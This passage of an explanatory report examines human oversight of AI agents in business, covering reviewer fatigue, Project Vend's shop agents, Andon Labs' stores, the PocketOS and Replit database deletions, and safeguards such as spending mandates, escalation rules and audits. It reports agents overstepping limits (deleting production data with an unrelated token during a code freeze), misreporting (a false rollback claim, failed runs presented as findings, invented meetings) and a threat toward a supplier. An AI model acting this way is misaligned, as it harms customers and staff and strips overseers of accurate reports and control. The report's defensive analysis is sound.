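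There are other reasons to be careful with these results. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) point out in *Human Oversight of Agentic Systems in Practice* that most empirical research on oversight uses controlled studies with artificial checking tasks. Participants have less at stake than a clerk whose missed errors cost an employer money, so they may check less carefully. But in several experiments a third or a half of the AI's work was wrong, and some of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants began to suspect traps. A clerk who sees one error in 50 claims has less reason to be suspicious, and might catch an even smaller share of the errors.

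### Green's objection and the reply

Poor review may do harm if it persuades an organisation to use a system it would otherwise reject. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) studied policies that allow governments to use algorithms as long as a person oversees or controls the final decision. Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. The policies nevertheless make flawed algorithms look acceptable, because a person appears to be in charge. When somebody gets hurt, the agency and the software vendor can blame the reviewer. Green proposes that before agencies use an algorithm, they show that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works.

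Suppose the retailer buys an agent that gets 10 percent of refund claims wrong. It would never let this agent run alone, but it feels safe with a clerk approving every decision. If the clerk catches 25 percent of the errors and makes a few correct decisions wrong, about 8 percent of claims still go wrong, all with the clerk's signature, compared with 1 percent when a clerk decides from scratch. Customers would have been better off if the retailer had never thought of adding an approver, because it would have left the decisions to clerks.

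People in that position seem to notice how little they control. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. A firm would probably struggle to justify holding people responsible for an outcome when they had no meaningful choice.

The hiring and lending experiments support Green's claim that people are weak overseers. His other claim, that oversight makes bad systems seem respectable, is about institutions, so laboratory experiments can't really test it. That claim seems plausible for firms too, given how loosely vendors use the phrase "human in the loop".

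The usual reply is that oversight fails when an organisation sets it up badly. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that an overseer is effective if and only if they have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. At the retailer, this means a clerk who can stop a payment, can see the delivery record, isn't exhausted and has some reason to disagree. If the retailer pays clerks by the number of claims they close, and nobody asks about bad approvals, the last condition fails even if the other three hold.

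Many of the failures described above fit this account. The beginners who checked code lacked knowledge, and the bank staff who put their employer first had intentions that did not fit the task. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* also mentions a success, in which child welfare experts in Britain corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. But in an experiment its writers ran, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article argues that the law should require tests of whether oversight works in each use.

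Green asks for something close to this, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both would reject an approval step justified only by a person's presence. They still disagree about how often a firm can meet the four conditions at a reasonable cost, and the answer is probably different for ten large refunds a week than for a thousand small ones.

### Ways to improve review

Asking for approval less often and including more information in each request could reduce fatigue. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares existing designs. A bare "Allow this action?" gives users too little information to decide, and showing the text of a computer command helps only people who can read it. Screening each action for risk and asking only about the dangerous ones is the only approach said to combine low fatigue with high security, but no commercial product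 in the comparison used it. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that prompts could show whether the user can undo the action.

For a large refund, a good approval request would give the amount, the delivery record and the rule the agent applied. The case for fewer and better requests is sensible, but it rests mainly on incident reports, interviews and simulations such as the one in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. A firm that tries this should measure whether reviewers catch more mistakes.

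Showing the evidence behind a recommendation helps in some designs but not in others. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks each legal requirement in a debt case and links its recommendation to highlighted passages in the original files. In a controlled study of 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6 percent more accurate on the average requirement and 26 percent faster than those without it. The gains were largest for requirements that meant searching many pages. The students had more time than court staff do. They also used the assistant to check a creditor's claim, which is easier to doubt than the assistant's own work.

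Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had less success with a new display for their browser agent. The display listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked them to screenshots. In a test with 12 people, half of the agent's answers were wrong. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. They found errors faster with the new display, but when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old one. Unlike the legal assistant's links, which led to documents that somebody else had written, the check marks came from the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement, the display marked it as met.

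A warning from other AI systems may also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three different language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't show whether the accuracy figure or the traffic light caused the improvement. Such a light will also miss any error that the other models share, and it may make reviewers less careful with cases marked green.

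Another proposal is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's, so that it cannot influence them. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this with 70 clinicians in the United States in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Clinicians who committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's analysis scored 82 percent, and those who saw the analysis first scored 85 percent. The difference could easily be chance, and the trial was only big enough to detect a gap of about 10 points or more. Clinicians without AI scored 75 percent, and the AI alone averaged 87 percent. Relying on an AI this accurate does little harm, so the trial is a weak test of what happens when the AI is wrong.

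The trial also found that the AI's supposedly independent analysis often repeated the clinician's diagnoses when it could see them. When clinicians went first, all three of their initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis in 48 percent of the sampled cases, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. A firm that wants two separate opinions must therefore hide each from the other. It also has to pay for a full decision by a person, which costs $8 per claim in the refund example, compared with $4 for a review. That makes the method too expensive to use on every claim, but affordable for a sample.

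The retailer can measure its clerks' catch rate by planting errors in the approval queue, as long as none of them can take effect. If the true rate is 60 percent, a test with 20 planted errors will usually give a result between about 40 and 80 percent, and one with 100 between about 50 and 70 percent. Even the smaller test would expose clerks who approve everything. The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 75 percent of the defects in the easiest task and 8 percent in the hardest, so a firm that plants only obvious errors will overestimate its clerks' catch rate.

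Telling reviewers how they did may improve their work. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, though practice could account for some of the increase. A very small comparison suggests that the extra care reviewers take after seeing the agent fail fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Planting a few errors every week is therefore likely to work better than running a large test once a year.

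The easiest measure is the overturn rate, the share of the agent's decisions that a reviewer changes. If it is close to zero, either the agent makes very few mistakes or reviewers are approving its decisions without checking them. A high rate doesn't show that reviewers are improving the decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who receive algorithmic risk scores, found that judges often override the recommendations but that only some of them do better than the algorithm. In one of the studies, judges followed the recommendation 70 percent of the time.

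In the refund example, a clerk who reviews 1,000 claims overturns about 17 of the agent's decisions, 12 of them correctly. A clerk who overturned 17 decisions at random would have the same overturn rate but would correct an error only about once every three weeks. To tell the two clerks apart, the retailer needs someone else to recheck a sample of the decisions each one overturned and a sample of those each one approved.

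## What has happened when agents ran business tasks without approval?

Human approvers miss many of an agent's mistakes, but a firm that removes them may still run into problems they would have prevented. One of the most detailed records of an agent working with few approvals comes from an office snack shop.

### A shopkeeper that lost money

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, let an agent run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, called Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It was instructed to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

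The agent decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. The customers were Anthropic employees, who wrote to it on the office chat system. The agent could search the web, keep notes and change prices at the checkout. It emailed Andon Labs for physical work, and the company's staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

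The shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Another employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal, and others wanted one too. The agent quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, and the shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought a large batch to sell for less than it had paid. For a time, the agent told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

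Employees also persuaded the agent to give them discount codes and free items, including a tungsten cube. When one of them questioned offering a 25 percent employee discount when 99 percent of customers were employees, the agent agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. A discount on one snack matters little, and an approver who saw only one might well have approved it. The damage came from repeating the same mistake, as with the retailer's 990 small refund claims.

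The agent did some of the job well. It quickly found suppliers for unusual requests, acted on a suggestion to sell specialised items by pre-order, and refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. Anthropic still concluded that it would not hire the agent. Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made the agent too willing to give customers what they asked for.

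On 31 March, the agent made up a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. It later claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning, it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

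Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, and the agent tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described a meeting with security that never happened, in which it supposedly learned that the episode was an April Fool's joke. After that it went back to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or exactly why it ended. A firm could hardly have anticipated this failure, and Anthropic points out that agents built on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons, so a chain with an agent in every branch might have the problem in all of them at once.

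### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that in the second phase, the shop largely eliminated weeks with a negative profit margin. The agent reliably found products, set prices that left a margin and completed sales, as long as the customer was acting in good faith. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, although Anthropic admits that the shop could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

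The sums were small. In one internal message, a second agent, which supervised the first, set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter and put sales so far at $2,649.20. It gave the amount still to earn as $12,287.25, but the correct figure is $12,350.80.

Anthropic had changed several things at once. It replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, rewrote the instructions, and gave the agent software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a stock system that always showed what each item had cost. The agent could also now collect payment before ordering, so customers could no longer request something expensive and then not pay for it.

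One of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic compares this procedure to the checklists that help human employees avoid common mistakes.

The supervising agent was much less successful. Anthropic named it Seymour Cash and made it chief executive, partly to stop the shopkeeper giving goods away. After it started, discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items halved. But it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A 25 percent discount on a $20 item costs the shop $5, while a refund costs it $20. Anthropic suggests that the shop may have become profitable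 despite the supervising agent.

That is an approval rate of about 89 percent, close to the 93 percent at which people accept permission prompts from Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic attributes the 89 percent rate to both agents running on the same model and sharing its weaknesses. The two also spent some nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", until firmer instructions stopped them. A third agent, which designed and ordered T-shirts and other branded goods, was more useful. It had a separate job, so the shopkeeper's model wasn't checking its own work.

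It isn't possible to tell how much of the improvement came from better models, because the new models, tools and procedures overlapped in time, and the customers, who were employees, grew tired of pressing for discounts. Separating these causes would have required running the old model with the new procedures and the new model with the old ones, but Anthropic describes no such comparison.

The kinds of mistake suggest that the procedures probably account for much of the improvement, though the models also mattered, since following a research procedure takes some ability. The worst losses in the first phase came from quoting prices without knowing the costs, and a stock system that displays the cost would help a weak model as well as a strong one. The habit of giving in to customers persisted after the change of model and appeared again in the chief executive.

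The agent was still not safe to leave alone after its results improved. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree to 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Another employee then told them that a 1958 American law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts. The deal was worth $260, so a spending cap would probably not have stopped it.

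In another case, an employee reported shoplifting, and the agent tried to hire the employee as a security officer, though it had no authority to employ anyone. It offered $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. The agent also accepted an unsupported claim about how colleagues had voted on a name for the chief executive, then announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive. People had to step in each time.

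The agent did not have full autonomy either. Anthropic deliberately gave it no way to pay suppliers, so it always had to check with a person before buying. The agents handled prices and customers, so the shop's profits are evidence for a mix of human approval and agent autonomy.

### From a simulation to a shop with staff

Before Project Vend, Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, a test in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine business. A simulation is better than a real shop for comparing models because it can give every model the same customers and starting cash, and repeat the run many times. A real shop can't be rerun under the same conditions, so if its sales improve, the cause may be the model, the season or a customer who has stopped asking for discounts.

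But a simulation contains only the situations its designers thought of, so it would include onion futures only if they had thought of them. Real customers also learn which requests work and tell each other. Anthropic gives this variety as a reason for setting up a physical shop. The shop was still partly staged, since Andon Labs stood in for the wholesaler in the first phase and the customers were AI company employees who enjoyed trying to make the agent fail. Wall Street Journal reporters also found ways to get free goods when Anthropic let them test the system in their newsroom, and Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) notes how quickly they manipulated it.

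At Andon Market, the store in that headline, an agent had far more to decide. According to blooloop's *Andon Market*, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on the premises and handed them to an agent called Luna, which designed the shop, advertised for staff and interviewed applicants by phone. When a reporter visited for Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), Luna was in charge of stock, prices, suppliers and hiring, while employees greeted customers and filled the shelves.

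Some of Luna's mistakes were ordinary retail errors, such as the surplus in Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, lists more worrying ones: false statements about the store, surveillance of employees and an attempt to hire somebody in Afghanistan. An AI system wrote that summary, so it is weak evidence for the details. If it is right, some of the harm fell on the staff and would not show up in the shop's accounts.

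By June 2026, Andon Labs was also running cafés. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that manages each business and other agents that handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. When a café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened résumés, held phone interviews and made offers without a person deciding anything. Andon Labs has added protections for the workers. These shops show that agents can now carry out most of the steps in opening and staffing a small business, but completing those steps does not mean the business will cover its rent.

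### How PocketOS lost its database

An agent with access to a company's computers can do far more damage in one action than a shopkeeping agent that loses a few dollars by mispricing an item. PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, suffered such damage on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

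PocketOS was using Cursor, a programming tool, with the model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in the login credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

To do that, it needed an access token, which works like a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and Crane did not know that it could also delete data. The agent sent Railway a single deletion command, which Railway's system carried out without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the live database that PocketOS's customers were using, and the backups that PocketOS could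 see disappeared with it.

The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy of its database and spent the day helping its customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some of its newer customers were still being charged but had no accounts in the restored database.

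Railway recovered the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, saying that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that the restored data was apparently complete, and Crane confirmed the recovery on 27 April. Before that, Railway had been unable to tell PocketOS for more than 30 hours whether recovery was possible.

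The two accounts disagree about whether narrower tokens were available. Crane says that every Railway token of this kind has full powers. Abdelwahab says that some tokens were limited to one project or environment, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. Either way, PocketOS thought its agent was working on a test copy, but the agent could delete anything the token could reach.

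A delay was the most clearly missing safeguard. When a person deleted a volume through Railway's website, Railway kept the data for 48 hours in case they changed their mind, but a delete command sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway has since applied the delay to both kinds of deletion.

Cursor's written instructions told the PocketOS agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation afterwards, the agent quoted the rules and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane calls this a confession, but it is poor evidence of why the agent acted as it did, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation from the record of the session, as an outsider could. It does show that the agent had the rules available and that they didn't prevent the deletion.

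An approval step might have helped, because a programmer who had asked for a routine fix would have had good reason to refuse a request to delete a volume. But the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, so an approver could have assumed, as the agent did, that it was test data. Someone who had already approved dozens of harmless commands that afternoon might not have read the command at all.

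Crane proposes a stronger approval step, in which the host asks a person to type the volume's name or confirm by text message, and the agent cannot do this itself. That would have told the person what was about to be deleted. It also wouldn't depend on the programming tool, whose controls can fail. In a December 2025 case that Crane cites, a Cursor agent deleted files after the user had told it to run nothing, and a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in the mode that should have stopped it. Even so, the 48-hour delay would have protected PocketOS more reliably than any approver, because it still works when everyone has missed the mistake.

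### Replit and the code freeze

Nine months earlier, an AI agent had deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur. Lemkin was building an application with the agent, which was made by Replit, a company whose software builds applications from plain-language requests. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change until further notice. The agent was supposed to be working on the development version.

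The agent again had more authority than its task required. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database and said this should never be possible. The freeze was only an instruction, and the software did not enforce it.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data by hand. If he had relied on the agent's answer, the loss might have become permanent. A firm investigating an agent's mistake should therefore check the systems themselves before relying on the agent's description of them.

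An approval step would have been more likely to prevent the damage here than at PocketOS. During a freeze, any request to change the database is suspicious, so an approver could have rejected the command without understanding it. Replit responded with measures that didn't rely on an approver. It automatically separated development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

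We can't tell from these two incidents how often agents do this kind of damage, because the many sessions in which an agent deletes nothing important don't make the news. But the incidents do show why a good record can mislead. An agent could run thousands of harmless commands with the same excessive access, and its owner would discover the problem only when a command went wrong.

### Which work agents finish alone

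Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, has tested agents on its own staff's work. This is a better guide to whether an agent can do an ordinary office job than the cases involving shops and deleted databases. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model received about as much background as a new employee would, its own workspace and one attempt, with no human help.

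Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. They warn that this does not mean 65 percent of the job is automated, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work the two models produced. Somebody still has to find and fix the problems, and the models may have met mainly the easier criteria.

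An agent's mistakes can be hard to find from its conclusions alone. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set the limit on their output so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A manager would have had to check the experiment's set-up to discover that the finding was false.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models reached the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A firm choosing between them by benchmark score would have missed this large difference. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.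 On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let an agent be the only judge of whether its work is finished.

Epoch's standard is strict, because employees can ask questions and revise a draft. Epoch also tested few tasks, and research is harder to specify than most office work. But other tests of large, open-ended projects had similar results. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports on projects that would take weeks and involve thousands of emails, transcripts and data files. The best model, Claude Fable 5, which is now two versions old, met every criterion on only 3 percent of the 91 tasks.

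Agents are improving quickly at such work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, a test in which agents attempt real freelance projects and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The 240 projects, worth $600 each on average, are in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The best agent's success rate rose from 2.5 to 16.1 percent in eight months, The Decoder reports. A client who accepted all of that agent's work would still have received substandard work about five times out of six.

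Agents do much better on narrow tasks with a clear standard. Epoch removed basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

The results from the software company that He and colleagues followed and from the Taobao experiment are also encouraging. Reversed code changes did not become noticeably more common at the company, and neither did returning customers at Taobao. But neither agent worked entirely alone, since engineers still directed the coding work and Taobao's workers could take over a chat.

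In most of these cases, the firm could say in advance what a good result looked like, and nobody gained from a bad one. Refund claims meet only the first condition. The retailer has a written returns policy and a delivery record for every order, but a customer with a false claim gains if the agent approves it. The shopkeeping agent in Project Vend dealt well with honest customers long before it could resist dishonest ones. If the retailer measures its agent's 2 percent error rate on ordinary claims, the rate will probably rise once some customers learn which false claims the agent accepts.

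## What lies between approving every action and approving none?

A retailer worried about dishonest customers doesn't have to go back to approving all 1,000 refunds. It can limit what the agent is able to do, hold some payments for a day, send certain claims to a clerk, check a sample afterwards, or have a second AI system screen the agent's actions. Each of these misses mistakes that another would catch, so they work best together.

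### Authority limits

The simplest limit on an agent's authority is a spending cap. If the payment system refuses any refund above $563 that a clerk hasn't approved, the agent can't lose more than $563 on one payment, however badly it reasons. But the cap doesn't limit how many payments the agent makes. An agent that paid all 990 small claims at $120 each would pay out $118,800 in a week without reaching the cap, so the retailer also needs a limit on the daily total.

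A cap also doesn't restrict what the agent buys or from whom. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent finds a cheaper quote elsewhere and takes it, it has stayed within the card's limit but bought from a seller nobody approved. A list of permitted suppliers would stop this purchase, but it would also block some good bargains until somebody adds the new seller.

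Firms can restrict an agent's actions in the same way. The refund agent might be able to return money to the card the customer paid with, but have no tool for sending it to a new bank account. This limit works only if the agent has no other way to take the same action, such as the stray token PocketOS's agent found.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) argues for "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the authority its task requires. The paper recommends that the access system enforce this limit, because written instructions cannot reliably stop prompt injection, where text hidden in a document or web page hijacks the agent. It also recommends that authority shrink whenever one agent passes work to another, so an agent that may edit proposals but not budgets could not give a helper agent access to the budgets. The paper supports this design with proofs and speed tests,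 which don't show how many losses it would prevent in a real firm.

Authority limits do not stop bad decisions that fall within them. A payment system cannot distinguish a $120 refund to a customer who is lying from any other $120 refund.

### A purchase under a spending mandate

Payment companies are developing limits that accompany each purchase, so that the seller and the card issuer can check them too. One scheme is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 and later donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure login. AP2 relies on mandates, signed digital records of what a user has authorised.

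AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample records for a purchase of women's size 9 gold sneakers. The user wants the agent to buy them on its own, so the agent drafts two "open" mandates. One lists the acceptable item, the quantity and the only permitted seller. The other allows a payment of up to $200 to that seller for that order. Both expire after an hour.

The user reads these conditions on a screen run by ordinary software, not a language model, and confirms them, for example with a fingerprint. The user can then leave. According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, the agent fills a cart, and the seller signs a record of its contents and price, $199 in this case. The agent signs "closed" mandates for this exact purchase and sends the payment mandates to the company that holds the user's card details. That company checks the mandates against the user's conditions and issues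 a payment token.

The agent passes the token to the seller with the mandates for the order. The seller checks that the cart meets the user's conditions, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart. Both then issue signed receipts. If the seller can't confirm that the order meets a condition, it can ask the user to approve the final purchase.

These checks would block a price of $250, a second pair or a different shop. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to perform them because it treats any agent as a possible attacker. A firm could use the same method for the supplier renewal, with the supplier as the only permitted payee. For repeated purchases, a mandate can set how often the agent may pay and how much it may spend in total.

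A mandate can't show whether the sneakers were worth $199. If the agent drafts the mandate for the wrong shoes and the user confirms without reading it, every later check will pass. The user still has to approve something, just earlier, and may skim it as people skim other approval requests. The signed records would help show who authorised what in a dispute, but the protocol leaves it to others to settle disputes.

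PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that sellers, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing a framework for sharing this information.

### Reversible actions and delays

A firm can give an agent more freedom where people can undo its mistakes. In auto mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, may edit files inside the project folder without any check, because programmers keep earlier versions and can restore them. Permanently deleting data gets much closer scrutiny. A retailer could let its agent issue store credit more freely than cash, since staff can cancel credit that the customer hasn't spent.

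When an action is hard to undo, the firm can delay it instead, as Railway now does with deletions. If refunds were held for a day, a clerk who found the agent misreading the returns policy could cancel every affected payment from that day.

A delay is useful only if somebody discovers the mistake before the delay ends. Somebody will notice a deleted database within minutes, but a wrongly paid refund may never be noticed, because the customer has no reason to complain. Delays also annoy honest customers. Some harm is immediate, such as when an email reveals another customer's address.

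### Escalation by rule

An escalation rule sends a case to a person when the case meets a condition the firm set beforehand. Many firms have such rules for their own staff. In one survey cited by PYMNTS, 57 percent of chief financial officers said they required two approvals or a confirming phone call for outgoing payments.

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes a set of rules for agents that pay in cryptocurrency. Before each payment, ordinary software checks the amount, time of day, recipient, payment network, transaction type, whether this is the first payment to that recipient, the balance that would remain, and the budget. If a payment fails any check, the request goes to the owner's phone or browser. Raising a spending limit requires a fingerprint or similar proof, so that a hijacked agent can't loosen its own rules.

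The software examines the payment itself and ignores the agent's description of it. This is a good principle for a refund system too, since an agent that has misunderstood a claim will also describe it wrongly. Wang's targets for a future test are to block at least 90 percent of unauthorised payments while stopping or escalating at most 5 percent of legitimate ones. The guarantee no longer holds if the agent can reach the signing keys without going through the checks.

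Rules are predictable, and they work even when the agent sees nothing wrong. But somebody has to think of each condition in advance, so rules are likely to leave out unusual cases such as onion futures.

### Escalation when the agent is unsure

The agent itself may notice that a case is odd, so a firm can also tell it to escalate when its confidence is low. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out how low. If the agent acts, the expected cost is its chance of being wrong multiplied by the loss from an error. If it escalates, the cost is that of the review. It should therefore escalate when

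confidence < 1 − (cost of review ÷ loss from an error)

If a review costs $4, the agent should escalate a $120 claim when it is less than 96.7 percent sure, and a $2,000 claim when it is less than 99.8 percent sure. These thresholds assume that the reviewer is always right. The clerk in the refund example is not always right, so a review is less valuable and the thresholds fall to about 93.7 and 98.8 percent.

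An agent's confidence can distinguish claims that a spending rule treats alike. If the agent is 99 percent sure of one $120 claim and 80 percent sure of another, only the second needs a clerk's review. But this works only if the agent's confidence is accurate. Suppose it misreads the returns policy and believes customers have 60 days to return goods when they have 30. It will be very sure about every claim made on day 45 and pay them all without escalating any. Raising the threshold won't help much, because the agent is as sure of these claims as of the ones it gets right.

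DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on tasks such as predicting whether a lender would approve a loan. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66 percent of 304 combinations of model and condition. They also differed greatly in how readily they acted without escalating. GPT-5-mini tended to act even when its expected accuracy was a little above 50 percent, while the smaller GPT-5-nano usually escalated unless its expected accuracy was above about 90 percent. A firm that changes models could therefore get a very different number of escalations without changing any rule.

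An average can hide such errors. GPT-5-mini estimated its overall accuracy at 80 percent, close to the true 78 percent, but it underestimated its accuracy by 38 points in one loan condition and overestimated it by 27 points in one comment-moderation condition. When the researchers both told it how serious a mistake would be and let it reason for longer, its rate of correct choices between acting and escalating rose from 65 to 87 percent.

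Even an overconfident agent may be able to rank its cases from most to least doubtful. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate, but concluded that it was still useful for this ranking. So the retailer could escalate the 20 claims a week that the agent is least sure of, however high its stated confidence in them. Training can also make stated confidence more accurate. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent on the outcomes of its own tasks and cut the average gap between its confidence and its success rate from 0.42 to below 0.12.

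It also matters when an agent is asked for its confidence. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five models for their confidence at every step of long research tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, confidence at the end of a task scored 0.85 at separating successes from failures, but confidence halfway through scored no more than 0.60. Agents often switch to a different line of search, so their confidence halfway through may concern a plan they later drop. This supports asking an invoice agent for its confidence just before it pays.

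A low score doesn't show that a person can help, either. In *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026), Zhang, Wan and colleagues compared two methods of deciding when to hand simulated household tasks to a stronger AI model. One handed a task over when failure looked likely, and the other when the stronger model looked likely to prevent that failure. The second method handed over fewer tasks (35 percent against 48) and succeeded at more (45 percent against 37). In the refund queue, a clerk can't settle a claim with no delivery record any better than the agent can, so the agent should ask the customer or the courier first.

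Many mistakes come from missing information that the agent never asks for. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary facts removed or made unclear. One task, for example, asked for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of races without defining "quick". The agents could ask a simulated colleague questions. In April 2026, the models tested solved 75 to 89 percent of tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but only 4 to 24 percent when they had to decide what to ask. They often filled the gaps with confident guesses.

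Newer models do far better on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Muse Wonder 1.0 now scores 79.7 on the leaderboard and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3, compared with 38.3 for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the April paper. These scores appear to be the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, which would overstate the performance of a refund agent that gets one attempt per claim. The higher scores also reflect better programming as well as better judgement about when to ask. An agent could still score well while asking a great many needless questions, which would exhaust a real colleague.

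### Audit samples

In an audit sample, a clerk checks a random share of the agent's decisions after they have taken effect. This is the cheapest protection against an agent that is confidently wrong, because the choice of cases doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. The check rarely recovers money lost in those cases, but it can reveal a fault that affects many others.

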